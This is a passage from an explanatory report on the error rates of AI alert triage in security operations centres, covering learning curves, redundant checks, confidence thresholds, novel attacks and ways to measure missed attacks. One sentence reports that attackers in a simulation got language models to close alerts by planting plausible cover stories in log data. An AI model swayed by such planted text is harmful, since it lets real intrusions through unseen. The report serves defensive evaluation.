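| Labelled examples of each kind of attack | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% |
| 250 | 3.3% |
| 500 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% |
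| 2,500 | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% |

The rate fell almost sevenfold as the data grew fiftyfold, from 50 to 2,500 examples. That corresponds to β = 0.49, at which a tenfold cut would take roughly 110 times the data. But the rate levelled off before it had fallen tenfold, and quadrupling the data after that brought no further improvement. The estimate is rough because results at 50 examples varied widely between training runs. Other methods improved less steadily. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% at 250 examples, 2.0% at 500 and 0.1% at 2,500.

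*On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (Illes, 2022), a master's project, measured how much malware several classifiers caught at a fixed low false-alarm rate. Each doubling of the training data raised the detection rate by about 2 percentage points for single decision trees and about 5 for random forests. Another tree-based method gained about 6 points per doubling up to 12,000 samples and almost nothing after that. If a random forest kept gaining 5 points per doubling, cutting its misses from 50% to 5% would take nine doublings, or 512 times the data.

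A malware filter that the US government has used for several years provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *Zipf-Gramming* (Raff, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) describes an update that roughly doubled the filter's training set, from 2.5 million files to 5.1 million, and also changed the features it uses. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught, rose from 73 to 90. On one set of malicious programs that every antivirus product had at first missed, detection rose from 0.1% to 80%. Because the features changed too, these gains can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

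A version trained on a public collection of about 19 million files scored only 81, despite having nearly four times as much data as the new filter. A learning curve holds only if the additional examples resemble the cases the system will face, and these apparently did not.

Making the model larger has had mixed results. In *CyberGFM* (2026), which looks for attackers moving between computers inside a network, increasing model size helped up to a point on one dataset but made results much worse on two others. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that performance on security tasks peaks at an intermediate size, and argues that larger models smooth over the anomalies that a detector needs to find. *CyberCertBench* (2026) found that larger models generally scored higher on security certification questions, which test knowledge, but answering an exam question is quite different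 from judging an alert.

No published learning curve appears to cover alert triage in a live SOC. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) comes close. It tests a triage model on sets of 8,900 to 139,000 incidents graded by customers' analysts, but it compares the results by region and does not show how performance changes with the amount of training data. Estimates of what a further tenfold cut in errors would require in a SOC are therefore based on other fields.

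### Errors across a whole investigation

So far each case has counted as one decision, but an AI agent takes many steps to reach a verdict. If all k steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the investigation succeeds with probability r^k.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |
| 99.995% | 99.9% |

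When errors are rare, the permitted error rate per step is roughly the permitted error rate for the whole investigation divided by the number of steps. A 20-step investigation therefore needs a per-step error rate one-twentieth of its overall target, or about 1.3 extra nines of reliability. If every nine takes the same resources, the extra 1.3 nines take 1.3 times as much as one. Under a power law, the same reduction in error takes 400 times the data with β = 0.5 and 160,000 times with β = 0.25.

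This calculation may overstate the failure rate for two reasons. First, failures may cluster in the same difficult investigations. With a 1% error rate per step, 18% of investigations fail if errors are independent, but only 1% would fail if all 20 steps always failed together. Second, an agent may notice and correct its mistakes. If it repairs 95% of them, a raw error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.05%, which is enough for 99% of investigations to succeed. For agents that run long investigations, learning to detect and repair mistakes may take fewer resources than learning to avoid them.

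A failed step doesn't have to cause a missed attack either. An agent that escalates whenever a query fails or the evidence is incomplete will produce extra work for analysts instead. But it can escalate only the failures it recognises. If it searches the wrong computer's logs and finds nothing suspicious, the investigation looks complete.

### What a second check buys

Another way to reduce errors is to have more than one system judge each alert. Suppose the SOC in the running example uses several checks, each with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and escalates an alert if any of them flags it. The miss rates multiply if the errors are independent, as with several alerts from one attack. The false-alarm rates roughly add.

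| Checks | Miss rate if errors are independent | If a tenth of each check's misses are shared | If half are shared | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1% | 5% | approaches 100% |

If the checks miss attacks fully independently of one another, each additional check cuts missed attacks tenfold, so the cost of each tenfold cut is constant. Going from one check to three would reduce missed attacks from one a day to one every hundred days, but raise the number of harmless alerts analysts see from 100 a day to about 300. If one attack in a hundred gets past every check, however, the miss rate can't fall below 1% no matter how many checks are added, and the third check adds little except false alarms.

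A majority vote of three independent checks cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2.8% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.03%. The improvement is smaller when the checks share errors, because an alert that misleads all three still gets the wrong verdict.

The cheapest form of repetition is to run the same model several times. This helps with mistakes caused by chance variation between runs, but not with those caused by missing information or a misunderstanding the model repeats each time. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), specially trained agents attempted security tasks up to five times, and each extra attempt helped less by the fifth. The scoring counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A SOC has no answer key, so if five runs disagree about an alert, someone still has to decide which is right.

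Spending more computation on each alert does not guarantee a better verdict. Benchmark tests of triage have found no improvement from extra computation. Tsegai and colleagues record an agent's computing effort separately from the quality of its decisions so that the two can be compared.

Using different kinds of model should make errors less alike, but there is little evidence of this from SOCs. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared the groups of alerts that three models ranked highest. The two anomaly detectors shared none of their top 32 groups, although two would be expected by chance. Ghifiardi and Rachman call this "coverage insurance".

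That conclusion is too strong, because half of the alerts in the test belonged to threats, so the models could choose different groups and all be right. When each model selected 300 of the 503 groups, the overlap for two of the three pairs was close to chance. The third model was also no better than chance at separating threats from harmless alerts overall. To know how much a second check would help, a SOC needs the number of attacks that both checks miss, which the paper does not report.

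### The cost today and the cost over time

All these calculations show the resources needed for a tenfold cut in errors at a single date, with a given technology. Over time, the same result takes fewer resources. *CyberCertBench* found that two newer models, with 14 billion and 24 billion parameters, scored close to an older one with 405 billion, about 17 times as many as the larger of the two. Better algorithms can bring similar reductions. Raff and colleagues estimated that their old method would take a month to process the enlarged training set. Their new one took four hours, making it about 180 times faster.

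Falling prices can make a power law look like a march of nines, because each nine can take the same amount of time even though it costs far more than the last at any given date. Suppose β is 0.5, so that each nine takes 100 times the resources of the one before, and the price of those resources halves every year. A SOC with a fixed budget could then afford another nine every 6.6 years. If β is 0.25, each nine would take 13.3 years.

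Karpathy's experience could fit this pattern. Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. At β = 0.5, that pace would have required Tesla's effective resources to double every three to four and a half months. Part of that growth could have come from increased spending and data, and the rest from design changes, so we can't tell from the interview which account of the cost is correct.

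The saving applies mainly to computing. Cheaper computers don't give an organisation more real attacks to learn from, and a SOC that gets better at keeping attackers out will have fewer. Raff and colleagues kept their old examples because old malware remains in circulation, so the training set has to grow just to keep up with new malware. Proving that a system has reached a lower error rate also takes more evidence with each tenfold cut, and much of that evidence has to come from people checking alerts by hand.

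## Rare and new cases, and why they go to people

A system trained on millions of alerts will still receive some that its training did not prepare it for, and most SOCs send these to a person. Whether people will always have to handle them depends on what makes them hard. The type of alert may be rare, the attack may be new, the organisation's normal activity may have changed, or the logs may not contain the fact needed to decide the case.

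### Four sources of hard cases

In The Hacker News, Ben-Hador, who runs the AI triage vendor Radiant, gives an example of a rare alert. A software supplier tells a customer that it has reset one of the customer's administrator accounts after noticing suspicious activity. The notice arrives in somebody's inbox, looks routine and matches no playbook. An analyst who had dealt with twenty such notices would know what to check, but few analysts have seen that many.

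Some attacks are unlike anything defenders have seen. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management product from the company SolarWinds, and customers installed it themselves. According to Ben-Hador, the signs included unusual requests to look up internet addresses, each of low or medium severity. An alert about one such request, from a server running a trusted product, would have looked like many harmless ones. A system could not have learned to recognise this attack from past alerts, because it had not happened before.

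An organisation's own behaviour also changes, which makes familiar evidence less informative. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. One kind of alert was triggered when a program ran on a computer for the first time. A detection system that combined many weak signals, giving less weight to frequent ones, caught 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. It caught only 5% once the company was installing 300 harmless new programs a day.

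The fact needed to decide a case can also be missing from every log. In late 2020 the security company FireEye received an alert that an employee had registered a new phone for signing in. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the company asked the employee, who said no. That answer exposed an intruder and led to the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. The intruder had signed in just as employees do, so the logs looked much as they would have if the employee had bought a new phone.

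A case can be hard for several of these reasons, as FireEye's was, but each reason has a different remedy. More examples help with rare types, and a new attack requires reasoning from general knowledge. When the organisation changes, somebody has to update the system. If a fact isn't in any log, it has to come from another source.

### Estimating how often new types appear

A SOC cannot count the types of alert it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If N is the number of cases seen so far, and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then

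probability that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ ÷ N

The reason is that if a randomly chosen case had arrived last, its type would have been new only if no other case shared it, which is true of N₁ of the N cases. In Hutter's model, the learner fails on every type it has not seen, so N₁/N also estimates its error rate.

Suppose the SOC in the running example groups a month's 300,000 alerts by the rule that fired and the activity that triggered it, and finds 600 types that occurred only once. The estimated share of later alerts that will be of a type not seen that month is 600 ÷ 300,000, or 0.2%. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is about 20 a day. People could handle that many, although it is twice the number of attack alerts.

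The result depends on how finely the SOC divides alerts into types. If it grouped them by rule alone, perhaps 30 types would occur once, and it would expect one new type a day. If it also separated them by user and computer, thousands would occur once. A sensible division puts two alerts in the same type only if the same investigation would settle both.

New types can be far more common when only attacks are counted. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, about 373,000 of them malicious. More than 150,000 of the malicious apps belong to no named malware family. If each were the only member of its own family, the chance that the next malicious app came from a new family would be about 40%. That estimate is probably too high, because the labelling software may have failed to recognise members of known families. But even if nine out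 of ten of the unnamed apps belonged to known families, the estimate would be 4%.

A single SOC usually has too few attacks for the method to give a useful result. For example, if the three attacks that raised alerts at the supercomputing centre were each of a different type, the formula would give 3 ÷ 3, or 100%.

New types of attack matter because systems do much worse on them. Canale's full system, in which Google's Gemini 4 model triaged the less clear-cut alerts, detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of other types. At those rates, if one attack in ten were of a new type, new types would account for 44% of all misses. Most of the loss seems to happen before triage, since the detection rate of the tuned rules alone dropped from 85% to 22%. Sending unfamiliar alerts to people doesn't help detect attacks that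 raise no alert.

### Testing detectors on later data

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future cases come from the same mixture as past ones, which is a poor assumption for intrusion detection. Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, but detecting new attacks means finding things that have no example. Normal network traffic also varies so much that an unusual event is often harmless.

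Researchers have since measured how detectors age by training them on older data and testing them on newer data. If they mix the dates, the training set may contain later variants of the malware in the test set, and one variant can be enough to identify many others. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) kept the dates in order for 259,230 Android apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 to 2018, with a realistic 10% share of malware. They found that biased tests can hide a drop in performance of up to 50%.

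Haque and colleagues later extended this kind of test to 2025. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best one on apps from the training years had these error rates:

| Test apps from | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64% | 1.3% |

A SOC that tracked only false alarms would have concluded that the detector was improving. But the detector's performance dropped sharply in 2017, partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, and fell again in 2024, so a good year does not show that a detector has stopped ageing.

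Canale's test on Windows malware is closer to normal practice than leaving a detector unchanged for a decade, and its results are much better. A detector trained on three months of data ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly over the next eleven months. But a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave 0.62% in one month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70–96% of samples from these new families, compared with 97–99% from known ones. Monthly retraining kept overall detection between 96% and 99.5%.

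Thresholds can also fail within days. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a detector on network traffic from Monday to Thursday and ran it on Friday's. Two of the three versions still scored most attacks higher than most harmless traffic, but the attacks' scores had fallen below the threshold, so these versions missed most of them. Here the SOC needs a new threshold rather than a new model, but it can only find the right threshold by having people label some recent cases.

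The organisation's normal activity often changes more slowly. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that 1,357 of 42,875 sampled traffic flows (3%) in one company's network had shifted after a month. Large business changes and system migrations cause bigger shifts, but staff usually know about them in advance. When Canale's simulated company went through a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, false alarms rose only from 30 to 35 a day.

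A change of development tools is less visible and can do more damage. Canale trained a malware classifier on raw file contents. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with development tools represented in its training data, but 30% of those built with other tools. A company that switched tools could therefore flood its SOC with false alerts about its own software.

There is less evidence about alert triage than about malware. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert filters in date order too. They also found persistent gaps in research on whether these systems work outside the organisation that trained them.

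### Attackers choose their methods

Attackers can switch to whatever a triage system closes, so a rare case can become common because the system handles it badly. This does not happen in most fields. For example, a word does not appear more often because a translation program gets it wrong.

Suppose 500 of the running example's daily alerts belong to a category in which one alert in 10,000 has come from an attack. If the SOC closed them all unread, it would miss one attack every 20 days. If attackers learned that these alerts went unread and moved half of their ten daily attacks into the category, the SOC would miss five a day, 100 times as many. The historical rate was correct, but it was measured when attackers had no reason to prefer that category.

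Attackers cannot normally see which alerts a SOC closes, but they can buy the same product and experiment on it, or reuse a method that worked against another customer. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android program that disguises the file listing its permissions and components so that analysis tools cannot read it properly. In Canale's simulation, attackers who could retry got language models to close more alerts by writing plausible cover stories into the data.

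It is harder to say how much such adaptation contributes to the ageing of detectors. In Haque and colleagues' test, misses rose while false alarms stayed low, as one would expect if malware authors were trying to avoid detection and ordinary developers were not. But Android and the mix of malware also changed over those years, so the data cannot show how much each cause contributed.

A SOC can make itself less predictable by sending a random share of the alerts in every category to people. If analysts see 5% of the alerts in a category that the system otherwise closes, an attacker who triggers 20 of them can expect one to reach a person. The analyst still has to recognise the attack, but the attacker can no longer rely on that category to avoid human review.

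### Deciding only when confident

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases in which its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Raising the threshold reduces both the errors and the share of cases the system decides. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. The table shows four points on this curve for an imaginary system tested on 10,000 past alerts, half of them from attacks.

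| Share decided by the system | Passed to people | Errors by the system | Error rate among decided alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 128 | 1.3% |
| 96% | 400 | 48 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 8 | 0.1% |

Passing the first 400 alerts to people removes 80 errors, or one for every five alerts. Passing on the next 600 removes one error for every 20 alerts, and the last 1,000 one for every 100. This pattern occurs whenever low confidence predicts errors well. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the error rate would stay at 1.3% however many alerts the SOC passed on.

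Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, uses alerts with known answers to find a threshold that the correct answer passes in, say, 95% of cases. The system decides a live alert only if exactly one answer passes, so the probability that an alert gets a wrong automatic answer is at most 5%.

That guarantee still allows a high error rate on the alerts the system decides. Li defines the risk as R = A × Q, where A is the share of alerts the system decides and Q is its error rate on those. With a limit of 5% on R, a system that decided 5% of alerts could get every one wrong and still comply. A system that decided nothing would also comply, so Li requires a minimum share of automatic decisions as well. In tests with six language models, three datasets and four risk limits, the measured risk stayed within the limit in 90% of combinations, and the systems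 correctly handled an average of 83% of alerts. The task was easier than triage, though, because every alert came from an attack and the model only had to identify which of four techniques the attack used.

The guarantee also requires live alerts to resemble those used to set the threshold, and new cases may not. A classifier's confidence usually reflects how much better one known answer fits than the others, so it can be high even when none fits well. Suppose the imaginary system, set to decide 80% of alerts, also receives 80 alerts from a new kind of attack that looks like routine backups, and closes them all with high confidence. Its errors rise from 8 to 88. The risk–coverage curve doesn't include these added errors because the SOC drew it before the new attack appeared.

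Canale found that a small language model trained for triage without examples of ten attack types wrongly closed 36% of alerts from those types, compared with 11% from familiar ones. The model stated 90% confidence in every answer because all of its training examples contained that figure, so no confidence threshold could separate good verdicts from bad ones. A second pass through the same training data cut wrong closures to 13% for the unfamiliar types and 2% for the familiar ones, but the stated confidence remained useless.

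The confidence levels that larger models give can also be unreliable. Canale measured two Google models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A score of zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

One alternative is to test separately whether a case is unfamiliar. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) summarises two systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that compare a new file with known examples and withhold the verdict if it fits them poorly. Haque and colleagues used a simpler test that measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known malware family.

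Such tests catch cases that look strange but miss attacks that look ordinary, like the SolarWinds lookup. They also flag harmless new cases. When only a small part of the traffic had changed, the drift detector in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* had an average precision of 50%, which the paper attributes to the rarity of changed samples. Axelsson described the same base-rate problem for attacks.

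A SOC can also decide which alerts need a person without using the model's confidence. In Canale's full system, fixed rules sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts. Of the 127 attacks the system detected in three simulations, 102 reached people regardless of Gemini 4's verdict. Gemini's verdicts lost none of the other 25, but they lost four attacks in three further simulations. But the rules protected attacks that already looked serious, and FireEye's phone alert would probably not have been one of them.

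### Missing skill or missing information

People disagree about how long rare and new cases will need human attention. One view is that general-purpose models can reason through an unfamiliar alert much as an experienced analyst does, so fewer cases will need a person after each new release. A model that has never seen a particular alert may still draw on knowledge of how the software works, what attackers want and which explanations are plausible.

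Some test results support this view. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave four models 135 alerts from two public datasets and asked which belonged to attacks. GPT-5 recognised almost all the harmless alerts, was highly accurate on the attacks, and outperformed the weaker models. The paper also suggests that newer models may need less step-by-step structure around them. But one of the datasets contributed only five attack alerts, and neither could test whether a model knows what is normal in a particular company.

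The opposing view is that many hard cases lack information, which reasoning cannot supply. Suppose 100 employees register new phones, one registration is an attacker's, and all 100 look the same in the logs. However good its model, a system that sees only the logs must either close every alert and miss the attack or escalate every alert and raise 99 false alarms. A better model might at least recognise that the evidence is insufficient. Tsegai and colleagues require this of their agent by instructing it not to close an alert merely because its searches found nothing.

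Canale's experiments allow a rough comparison between using a better model and giving a model better information. Replacing a smaller Google model with Gemini 4 raised the share of attacks that reached analysts from 30% to 37%. Giving Gemini 4 alerts that combined evidence about linked people, devices and programs raised the share from 37% to 67% without increasing false alarms. Part of that gain arose because an attack then often raised several alerts, so Gemini could wrongly close one and the attack would still reach analysts. But information also mattered to the smaller model, whose share dropped from 30% to 21% when Canale removed the tables that link accounts, devices and services.

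Missing information can sometimes be found. Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues point out in *DEEPCASE* that a single event is often too little to judge without the events around it, and those may already be in the logs. An approved change may be recorded in a ticketing system that nobody has connected to the triage agent. Elastic gives its triage system past cases for a similar reason. Skill helps here because a more capable agent is better at working out which record would settle the question.

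Two security engineers, Gupta of the lender Exeter Finance and Mittal of Tyson Foods, found AI most useful for this kind of evidence-gathering. According to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), their assistant gathered evidence that analysts had previously collected from five to seven tools. They reported that the average time to detect a threat fell by 36%, but they called AI "dangerous when it guesses" and left every decision to a person. Their pilots did not test whether a stronger model with the same evidence could have decided safely.

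Other facts exist only in somebody's memory. An agent could have messaged FireEye's employee about the phone, but an attacker who controlled the employee's account might have answered. A call to a known number would be safer, and software may eventually make such calls reliably. Some questions, such as whether a supplier may keep using an account after its contract ends, have no answer until a person with authority decides.

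Information can also be lost permanently. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Petrillo of the security provider BlueVoyant describes cases where months of data are missing or software can no longer read a firewall's logs after an update, and concludes that such cases need human experts. A person cannot recover unrecorded data either, but can question the people involved, repair the logging and decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

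Each vendor's opinion matches what it sells. BlueVoyant argues that people must lead and sells a service in which they do, while Ben-Hador says that Radiant's AI handles every alert, including the rare ones. The evidence supports a position between the two. Better models should reduce the number of cases that are hard because they are rare or technically unfamiliar, but they will help with missing facts only where organisations give them access to the right records and people.

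A SOC can measure how many of its rare cases a better model might settle and how many depend on information the system can't reach. When analysts settle a case the system passed to them, they can record whether the system already had access to the deciding fact. If it did, a better model might have settled the case. If the analyst had to open another database or call someone, either the system needs a connection to that source or the question still needs a person.

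## Measuring error rates inside one SOC

Analysts record how they settled each case, but only for the alerts that reached them. To count the attacks its system missed by closing their alerts, a SOC can re-examine closed alerts, plant imitation attacks, or compare its list of attacks with someone else's. Each method takes more work as errors become rarer.

### Why misses are harder to count

In the running example, analysts find about 3,000 false alarms a month in their ordinary investigations. That is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate at between about 0.96% and 1.04%, with no work beyond recording each verdict. The system also misses about 30 attacks that month, which are among nearly 300,000 closed alerts that nobody normally reopens.

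Running the same system on those alerts again would not find its errors. *Security Product Efficacy*, a post on the blog text/plain by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, compares this to asking a child to mark their own maths test straight after taking it. The child has no answer key and has learned nothing new, so every answer still looks right.

### Random samples of closed alerts

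The simplest check is to draw closed alerts at random and have analysts investigate each one from the beginning. Suppose they check n alerts and find no attacks. If a share p of all closed alerts belongs to attacks, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

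For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

| Closed-alert error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
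|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |

Each further nine takes ten times as much checking to prove, even if Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same work to build. The 5,000 hours in the third row would occupy about three analysts for a year.

Those reviews must also find no missed attacks. If they find one, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the SOC needs 47,000 reviews to support the same claim. The system in the running example wrongly closes about 1 alert in 9,900, so a sample of 30,000 would contain three missed attacks on average. To have an even chance of a sample with none, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 43,000, several times lower than the rate the SOC wants to prove.

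The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a particular age or sex. If 300 of the 30,000 reviewed alerts came from cloud services, the SOC has ruled out only error rates above 1% for cloud alerts.

A low closed-alert error rate also proves less than it seems to about the miss rate. One missed attack in 10,000 closed alerts is about one a day in the running example, against nine that the system catches, so the 5,000 hours of clean reviews would establish only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Getting below 1% would take some 300,000 reviews. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general relation. To estimate a miss rate m with a standard error of w from a random sample of all alerts, a SOC needs about

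N = m(1 − m) ÷ (w² × p)

alerts, where p is now the prevalence of attacks. Measuring the example's 10% miss rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 138,000 alerts, because only 138 of them would be attacks. At the supercomputing centre's prevalence of roughly 1 in 10,000, it would take about 1.4 million.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors that sample their own output. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that experts at Intezer, an AI triage vendor, review a random 5% of all alerts, which keeps the margin of error below 2% at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide for measuring misses. In the running example, only 0.1% of alerts are real attacks, so even a system that closed every alert unread would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Reviewing 5% of alerts would still mean checking 500 a day, which would take 83 hours, and would find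 a missed attack about once every 20 days.

### Sampling the likeliest misses more heavily

Some closed alerts are much more likely than others to be missed attacks. Suppose that the example's system closes 500 alerts a day with low confidence and that these include 80% of the missed attacks. If the SOC can review 500 closed alerts a day, it could draw all 500 at random from the closed alerts, or take 250 from the low-confidence group and 250 from the other 9,391.

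If the SOC reviews a larger share of low-confidence alerts than of the others, it has to weight each missed attack that reviewers find by the number of alerts it represents. Reviewers see half of the low-confidence alerts, so a miss in that group counts as 2. They see 1 in 38 of the others, so a miss there counts as 38. The table compares the two designs over 30 days in which the system actually misses 30 attacks.

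| | All at random | Half from the low-confidence group |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Missed attacks found, on average | 1.5 | 12 |
| Typical error in the estimate of 30 misses | 24 | 16 |
| Misses a day that could remain among the other alerts after clean reviews | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The main benefit is finding 12 missed attacks, which staff can study to learn why the system closed them. The estimate of the total improves less, because a single miss found among the ordinary alerts can raise it by 38. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the SOC reviews fewer ordinary alerts. It therefore has weaker evidence about the group in which it does not expect attacks, where a new kind of attack may well be.

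Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the weights after each batch of labels. It starts from the system's own scores, draws a small batch for people to label, and uses those labels to re-estimate where the informative cases are before drawing the next batch. On a task of matching products between two shops, where only about one pair in a thousand matched, random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of methods that favoured informative cases. So did stratified sampling in proportion to group size, because it gives rare cases no extra weight. The advantage was smaller on datasets where the two classes were closer in number. The labels in these tests came with the datasets, so the tests don't show how well the method works when reviewers make mistakes.

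Their proofs also require that every case that could affect the result has some chance of being sampled. If a SOC never samples alerts from its backup servers, it cannot correct for the omission by weighting the alerts it does sample.

### Seeded attacks and red teams

In a seeded attack, somebody on the security team imitates one step of an intrusion, for example by copying dummy files as a thief would copy real ones. The team knows the resulting alert should be escalated and checks whether triage does so. If triage catches all 300 of 300 seeded attacks, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1%. If each attack takes half an hour to prepare, run and clear up, the whole test takes 150 hours. Supporting the same claim with random reviews would take 50,000 hours, because reviewers would have to search for attacks among thousands of harmless alerts.

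The result holds only for attacks like those seeded. In Canale's simulation, the full system detected 17% of attacks of unfamiliar types. If one in ten real attacks were of an unfamiliar type, a system with that detection rate would miss about 8% of real attacks, even if it caught all 300 seeded attacks and every familiar real one.

Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 300 attacks are ten versions each of 30 techniques, and the system treats all versions of a technique alike, the SOC has only 30 independent results. Those results rule out only a failure rate above about 10% of techniques. Old attacks also add little evidence. text/plain points out that collections of known malicious files often include attacks on software flaws that vendors patched decades ago.

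A SOC can plant either an alert or the activity that should cause one. A planted alert tests only triage, while planted activity also tests the detection rules and any exceptions staff have added to them. If the activity raises no alert, the SOC should count that as a detection failure rather than a triage miss. Both kinds of test have to look real to the system. An AI agent that reads "redteam-test" in a computer's name may escalate the alert for that reason alone, or close it as an authorised exercise. Planted cases can also help keep human reviewers attentive.

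A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission, usually without warning the SOC. Its members choose their own methods and adapt when something fails, so they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to seed a test for. But a full exercise takes weeks, and few organisations run many. If a SOC catches the red team in all four of a year's exercises, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Red-team exercises are therefore better at finding faults than at measuring rates. Afterwards, the red team and the SOC can review the whole intrusion together to see which steps raised no alert and which raised alerts that triage closed.

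### Later discoveries and second detectors

A SOC learns of some missed attacks later, for example when the intruder triggers another rule or a customer finds stolen data for sale. It can then search its closed alerts for earlier signs of the same attack, as the supercomputing centre's team did when it found five alerts from scans a month before the database break-in. text/plain also suggests keeping copies of suspicious files and judging them again days or weeks later, when the security industry may have learned to recognise them.

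These misses are real attacks rather than simulated ones, but counting them gives only a minimum because some attacks are never discovered. Recent months also look better than they should, because there has been less time to find their misses. To tell whether it is improving, a SOC should compare months allowing the same time for discovery, for instance by counting only the misses found within 90 days of each month's end.

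A second, independent source of detections allows an estimate of the attacks that neither source found. Biologists count animals this way, and National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes the basic procedure. Researchers mark the animals in a first sample, take a second one and see how many of its members already carry a mark. If the samples contain n₁ and n₂ animals and m appear in both, the estimated population is

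N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the example's triage system catches 270 attacks in a month. A separate team searches the logs of individual computers and finds 60 attacks, 54 of which the system also caught. The formula gives 270 × 60 ÷ 54 = 300 attacks in total, so the system missed 30, or 10%. The team's list alone gives the same rate, because the system missed 6 of those 60 attacks. Because the team found so few attacks, the 95% range for the miss rate is wide, from about 4% to 20%.

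The formula assumes that being on one list does not affect an attack's chance of being on the other, as *Exploring Capture-Recapture Methods* stresses. Security detectors tend to violate this assumption because they all find loud attacks more easily than quiet ones. If another 60 attacks that month left traces that neither source could see, the estimate would still be 300, but the true total would be 360 and the true miss rate 25%. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two lists of fraudulent websites and had to deal with evasion by the criminals and lists that favoured certain kinds of site. Geer (2015) nevertheless urged security researchers to borrow the technique rather than invent their own. The technique is most useful when the two sources rely on different evidence, and the resulting miss rate is best read as a minimum.

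### Acceptance sampling at Expel and InfoGuard

Factories have long decided whether to accept a batch of goods by inspecting a random sample and rejecting the batch if more than a set number of the sampled items are faulty. The international standard for this is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, 2026). The user chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the highest average percentage of faulty items that still counts as acceptable. Tables then give the sample size and the number of faulty items allowed.

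*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security provider Expel applied the standard to its human analysts. In its example, the analysts judge about 500 alerts in a day and investigate 30 in depth. A program picks 20 alerts and 5 investigations at random, and an inspector reviews each using a check sheet, which covers points such as whether the analyst took the right action. The day's work fails if the inspector finds more than four defects. Staff fix the defects and track them by type. When the checks showed that analysts were investigating alerts from Amazon's cloud in different ways, Expel automated those investigations.

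InfoGuard, a Swiss provider, uses the same logic for analyses that AI drafts. According to Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, a batch consists of similar incidents from similar customers over a set period, and each error belongs to one of three classes:

- Class A errors can cause real harm, such as a missed or misjudged high-severity incident.
- Class B errors are serious but have no immediate effect on security, such as a justification that nobody can follow.
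- Class C errors are procedural.

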